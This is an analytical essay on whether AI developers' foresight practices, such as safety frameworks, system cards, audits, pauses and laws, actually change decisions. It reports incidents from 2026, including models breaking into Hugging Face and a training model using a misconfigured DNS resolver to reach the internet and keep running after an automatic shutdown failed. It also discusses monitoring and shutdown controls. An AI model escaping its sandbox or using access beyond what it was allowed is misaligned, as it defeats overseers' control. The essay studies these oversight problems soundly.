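In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if the company didn't mention it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example)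 and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

| Company | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
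| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is only 18%, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison may be the 54% that a company would score by copying the best existing provision for each criterion. The gap suggests that most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that already exist.

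The worst result for foresight is on commitments to look for unknown risks, where nine companies scored zero and the other three scored at most 10%. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find such risks, but it now scores close to zero.

The companies did much better on describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. That counts against the idea that the frameworks are pure ritual. But most of the frameworks leave pausing to the company's discretion, and executives usually have the final say, so outsiders often can't tell which finding would change the decision.

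Some frameworks have also become harder to check. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would cross its threshold for AI research, but the next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave a clear reason. Anthropic explained its February 2026 changes at length, which gave readers reasons they could challenge.

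The scoring has a large limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, in that it grades what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might do excellent work and publish little about it. The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them far too high.

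SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ranking, and Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Public scores might encourage ritual, because a company can raise its mark by adding a page about risk culture, which is much easier than changing the culture. Rae and Provan's distinction also applies here, since a thorough framework is evidence of safety work. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks are currently better suited to companies' own learning than to helping outsiders hold them to account.

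### Which parts of a system card could stop a release

A developer publishes a system card with the model, so the card itself comes too late to affect the decision to release. But many of the results in it come from tests staff ran before the release. The table shows a rough judgement of which results could have changed that decision, based on how developers describe their procedures.

| Part of the system card | Could it have stopped the release? |
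|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes, if leadership saw the results in time. Such tests kept Mythos Preview from general release. |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Yes, at least until staff had repaired the weakness. |
| Tests of the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy | Only if the developer treats them as launch requirements. OpenAI promised to do so after the GPT-4o update. |
| Scores on general tests of skill | Hardly ever for safety reasons, since a high score is a reason to release the model. |
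| Descriptions of known limitations | Probably not, if staff write them after the decision. |

Readers usually can't tell which results arrived in time to affect the release decision. A developer could easily fix this by listing, with each important result, the date the people who approved the release saw it and the result that would have led them to delay. If staff can't say what result would have led to a delay, the test had no clear role in the decision, though it may still be good science.

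### When the consequences are too severe

The obvious way to stop foresight from becoming ritual is to attach serious consequences to its findings. Anthropic tried this through a policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the writing of Anthropic's current one, described the results in February 2026.

He thinks the policy worked well for protections against biological and chemical weapons. Making a model hard to trick needs help from many teams, including those that run the product, handle customer complaints and work with other companies that offer the model. He expects that without a public requirement, some teams would have cared, others would not have, and the protection would have been weak.

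Staff generally understood the next level of safeguards to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The goal seemed out of reach, so the urgency disappeared. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed a threshold and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

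Nobody has to be dishonest for such pressure to matter. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company *C*, and prevents harm worth *H* if the model really is dangerous. If the company thinks the model is dangerous with probability *p*, declaring is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

A 10% chance of danger is enough for a declaration if *C* is a tenth of *H*, but the company will want to be at least 50% sure if *C* is half of *H*. The same test result can therefore lead to a declaration under a mild policy and a request for more evidence under a severe one.

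Karnofsky is defending a policy he designed, so his account is not neutral. But his admission that staff felt this pressure is embarrassing to Anthropic, which makes it more believable. GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the change, but notes that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises.

Critics worry that a policy without consequences leaves only paperwork. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also judges that argument itself, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that the model is safe. He also fears that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause if it no longer has to be ready to pause.

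Karnofsky replies that writing a report can change what people do even if its conclusions don't block anything. When Anthropic wrote up its protections against biological weapons, staff had to gather information from many teams, which showed them where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. He expects public goals to work similarly, because missing one would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews.

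This is decent evidence that the reports are not rituals, since they affected decisions about filters and exemptions. But it comes from one insider, and writing the reports did not prevent the long gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' conversations. Nothing in his account suggests that a report has delayed a release, either. Mowshowitz accepts that reports are more likely to be honest if they can't block a release, and that they may still inform the decision.

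Both sides have a point, because consequences affect both numbers in the formula for changing a decision. Here are some invented figures.

| Consequence of a bad finding | Chance that staff report one | Chance that the company acts on it | Chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of several years | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| A delay until staff finish a safeguard | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
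| A paragraph in a report | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Very severe consequences can discourage people from making a finding, and very mild ones let the company ignore it. The real figures are unknown, but Anthropic's experience fits the pattern. The requirement that worked was difficult and expensive, but staff could meet it.

### A ranking

No study has compared how readily different foresight practices become ritual, so the order below, from most to least likely, is a judgement. It is based on whether a practice can produce a result that its owners did not choose, and whether someone who can act on that result sees it in time.

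| Rank | Practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impact statements and general lists of risks | An author can always fill the page, and usually no decision depends on it |
| 2 | Risk matrices | Staff choose the ratings, and standards encourage the grid whether or not anyone uses it |
| 3 | Scenario exercises and horizon scans | Events can't easily prove them wrong, and often nobody has to respond |
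| 4 | System cards and risk reports | The company judges its own case, though it leaves dated statements that others can check |
| 5 | Pre-mortems | A team can change its plan the same day, but probably won't if it has already announced the plan |
| 6 | Capability tests and red-teaming | A model can produce a result that nobody wanted, though staff may explain it away |
| 7 | Forecasts that someone scores | The outcome arrives whatever the forecaster hoped for |
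| 8 | Limited release with monitoring | Staff see real failures and can withdraw access quickly |

Scored forecasts are less likely than most foresight practices to become ritual, partly because companies tend to abandon them, as they often have with internal prediction markets. Rituals survive because they make nobody uncomfortable, but a company that wants to keep scored forecasts will probably have to prevent its own managers from dropping them.

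A practice can also become more of a ritual over time, as an early-warning test does once every new model passes it. Replacing or stopping the test fixes this. Anthropic stopped its regular check of training data once the check seemed redundant. That is a good sign, because a company that treated the check as a ritual would have had no reason to look at the results. The risk is that the check would have found something later, even though it had seemed redundant.

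## What makes a warning change a decision

Even a foresight practice that has not become a ritual can fail, because managers may believe a warning and still do too little about it. The American instant-camera maker Polaroid began research on electronic imaging in the early 1980s. By 1989 it was spending over 40% of its research budget on digital imaging, according to a study by Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000). By 1992 its engineers had a working digital camera that took much sharper pictures than most rivals' cameras. Polaroid did not sell a digital camera until 1996, when dozens of competitors were already in the market, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

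Polaroid sold its cameras cheaply and made its profits on film, which a digital camera doesn't need. Vecchiato and colleagues cite it as a case where managers' past experience limited their response to change. They add that a manager can be unsure how the world will change, how that will affect the firm, or what the firm could do about it. Polaroid knew roughly how photography would change but had no business plan its senior managers would accept, so a better forecast would not have helped much.

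Fear kept Nokia from responding well to Apple's iPhone, according to Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016), who conducted 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to find out why the company lost the smartphone market. Top managers knew that the iPhone had better software, and they feared rivals and investors, so they pressed for quick results. Middle managers feared their superiors and exaggerated their progress. The top managers therefore overestimated what Nokia could deliver and put too little into the new operating system it needed. The interviews took place after the failure, when people had reasons to blame each other, but the account explains how managers who know about a threat can fail to see how badly their company's response is going.

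### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its strongest models in research jobs where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

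OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the Astra test results. The break-in was probably the stronger reason for the two-week pause. The first stoppages came before the Astra results, and OpenAI later said it had paused after the break-in to give itself time to strengthen its training infrastructure.

The next pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfigured DNS resolver, a server that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had already rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after July to prevent this kind of escape.

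Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

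| Pause | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | An incident and a test result |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | A judgement that its standards should be higher |

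Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three that looks like pure anticipation, but the passage contains no test result, date or probability, so nobody can score the judgement behind the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, and outsiders can't easily check this.

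The six-week delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay.

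Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the wait could be worthwhile even if it barely affects when full automation arrives.

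Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry in September and said publicly that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within about two weeks, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, but the timing doesn't show that the resignation influenced him. A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the company's next risky decision.

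### Someone with authority to stop

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they worried that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The engineers' warning was specific and came in time, but they had no power to stop the launch.

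Since August, OpenAI's default response to its most serious alerts has been to stop the activity. When its monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it. This rule would have been useful in June, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious test.

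The September escape showed that permission to stop a model is not enough. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards since then, including a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

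The main objection to giving many people this power is the harm caused by false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 training jobs is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous jobs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 jobs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, just under one true alarm. When about 99 out of 100 alarms are false, staff may start to dismiss them all without looking. A company therefore has to keep improving the monitor as well as protect the people who act on its alarms.

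Authority over a single training job is also much narrower than authority over a product. OpenAI's leadership can still reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations about a release.

### A trigger agreed beforehand

The Astra decision is the best evidence for agreeing on a trigger in advance. OpenAI's framework already defined the Critical level for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks without human help. Staff could therefore discuss whether Astra might fit a written description, instead of arguing about how much hacking ability was too much. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also reports that OpenAI had tightened controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology.

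A company that sets its own trigger for action can also change it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reports criticism of that clause. OpenAI says it would first check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it. Still, the clause means that a competitor's lack of safeguards could lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

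Triggers also cover only the dangers somebody thought of. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It plans to add rules for the environments models operate in, because the models had done harm during testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

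### Reviewers who do not depend on the project

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so managers who want to release a model can't easily suppress a bad finding. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things such auditors could examine: the model, the systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about its abilities, but it goes out of date quickly and can delay a release. An audit of decision-making stays valid for longer and causes less disruption.

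The Polaroid and Nokia cases suggest that auditing decision-making deserves more attention than it gets. An auditor could check who saw a bad test result, when they saw it, and whether anyone overruled it. Auditors of the surrounding systems might also have asked OpenAI before July why its monitoring did not cover every test in which models could use tools. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extended to such questions. They accept that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent, and cite earlier work suggesting that this is especially hard in fast-moving, founder-run companies.

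Outside reviewers are easier to trust but usually see less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues call the lowest level the peak of current practice and say that the top two are not yet feasible. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when their assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days.

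In January 2026, when this proposal appeared, most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers that gave reviewers more access could strongly influence what those reviewers examined and published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing that late leaves the company little time to change its plans, and it could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development.

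Access has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models.

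Embedded evaluation is too new to show whether it changes decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could pay for much better reviews, but with so much invested in the partnership, Accenture may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic.

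Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's role to bank supervision. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has nothing similar behind it. The objection is largely right, although publication alone can drive away a company's customers or push legislators to act.

### Rivals and laws that make stopping cheaper

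Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores one point more by continuing than by slowing down. If both reason this way, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A two-point penalty for continuing would reduce the bottom row to 2 and −1, making slowing down the better choice in both cases.

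When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic did not follow. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, all three pauses happened without a legal requirement or an agreement between rivals, so companies can evidently stop for a few weeks. A company that fears another break-in may even gain by stopping alone. The prisoner's dilemma matters much more for long pauses. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and no company is likely to accept that while its competitors continue.

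Both companies now ask for common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes required risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei would also let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules and, until Congress acts, two California bills on independent assessment and standards for auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not shield companies from being sued. A company may support rules partly because they would restrain its rivals, but that doesn't make the rules bad.

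### What the law already requires

The European Union's code of practice is the most explicit about forecasting. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must also identify risks through a structured process and write scenarios for them. The risks they identify must include the same four dangers as OpenAI's own list.

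As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code also requires a company to assign responsibility for checking whether its risk management is adequate and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Companies should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set much of the standard themselves. The code has no rule for scoring the forecasts afterwards, so a company could give a very wide range of dates every year and never be wrong.

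California's SB 53 regulates a company's commitments more than its predictions. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds and how the results affect decisions about release and extensive internal use. If it fails to follow its framework, it can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the thresholds some legal force, but the company can still loosen them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

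SB 53 also addresses the problem that Vuori and Huy found at Nokia. It protects staff who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than California's usual 15 days. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

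Of the three fines, only the European one is large enough to matter much in a calculation like the one in the table above. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1 million for one violation in California, but up to $1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

### Germany's early-warning duty

Germany's requirement that companies look ahead is much older. After several corporate failures and near-failures in the 1990s, a 1998 law required the boards of stock corporations to take suitable measures, including setting up a monitoring system, to detect early any developments that could threaten the company's survival. At listed companies, the auditor must judge whether the system can do this.

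The duty has produced compliance. In 2007 a Munich court overturned the shareholders' approval of a board's work because the company had not properly documented its early-warning system, which gave other boards a strong reason to document theirs. Until 2020, the auditing profession's guidance excluded a board's response to a detected risk from the audit, so an auditor could approve the early-warning system of a company that detected a threat and then ignored it, as Polaroid in effect did.

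The evidence that firms anticipate risks better is much weaker. There seems to be no good study comparing German firms before and after 1998 with similar firms elsewhere, which would be needed to find out. The best-known failure under the law is Wirecard, a listed payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Wirecard is a slightly unfair test, because the fraud involved senior managers, and an early-warning system that reports to the board is poorly placed to detect that.

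In 2021 Germany responded by requiring listed companies to have appropriate and effective internal control and risk management systems. Auditors still don't have to check whether last year's list of threats included this year's crisis, although that would be a simple test of whether the system works.
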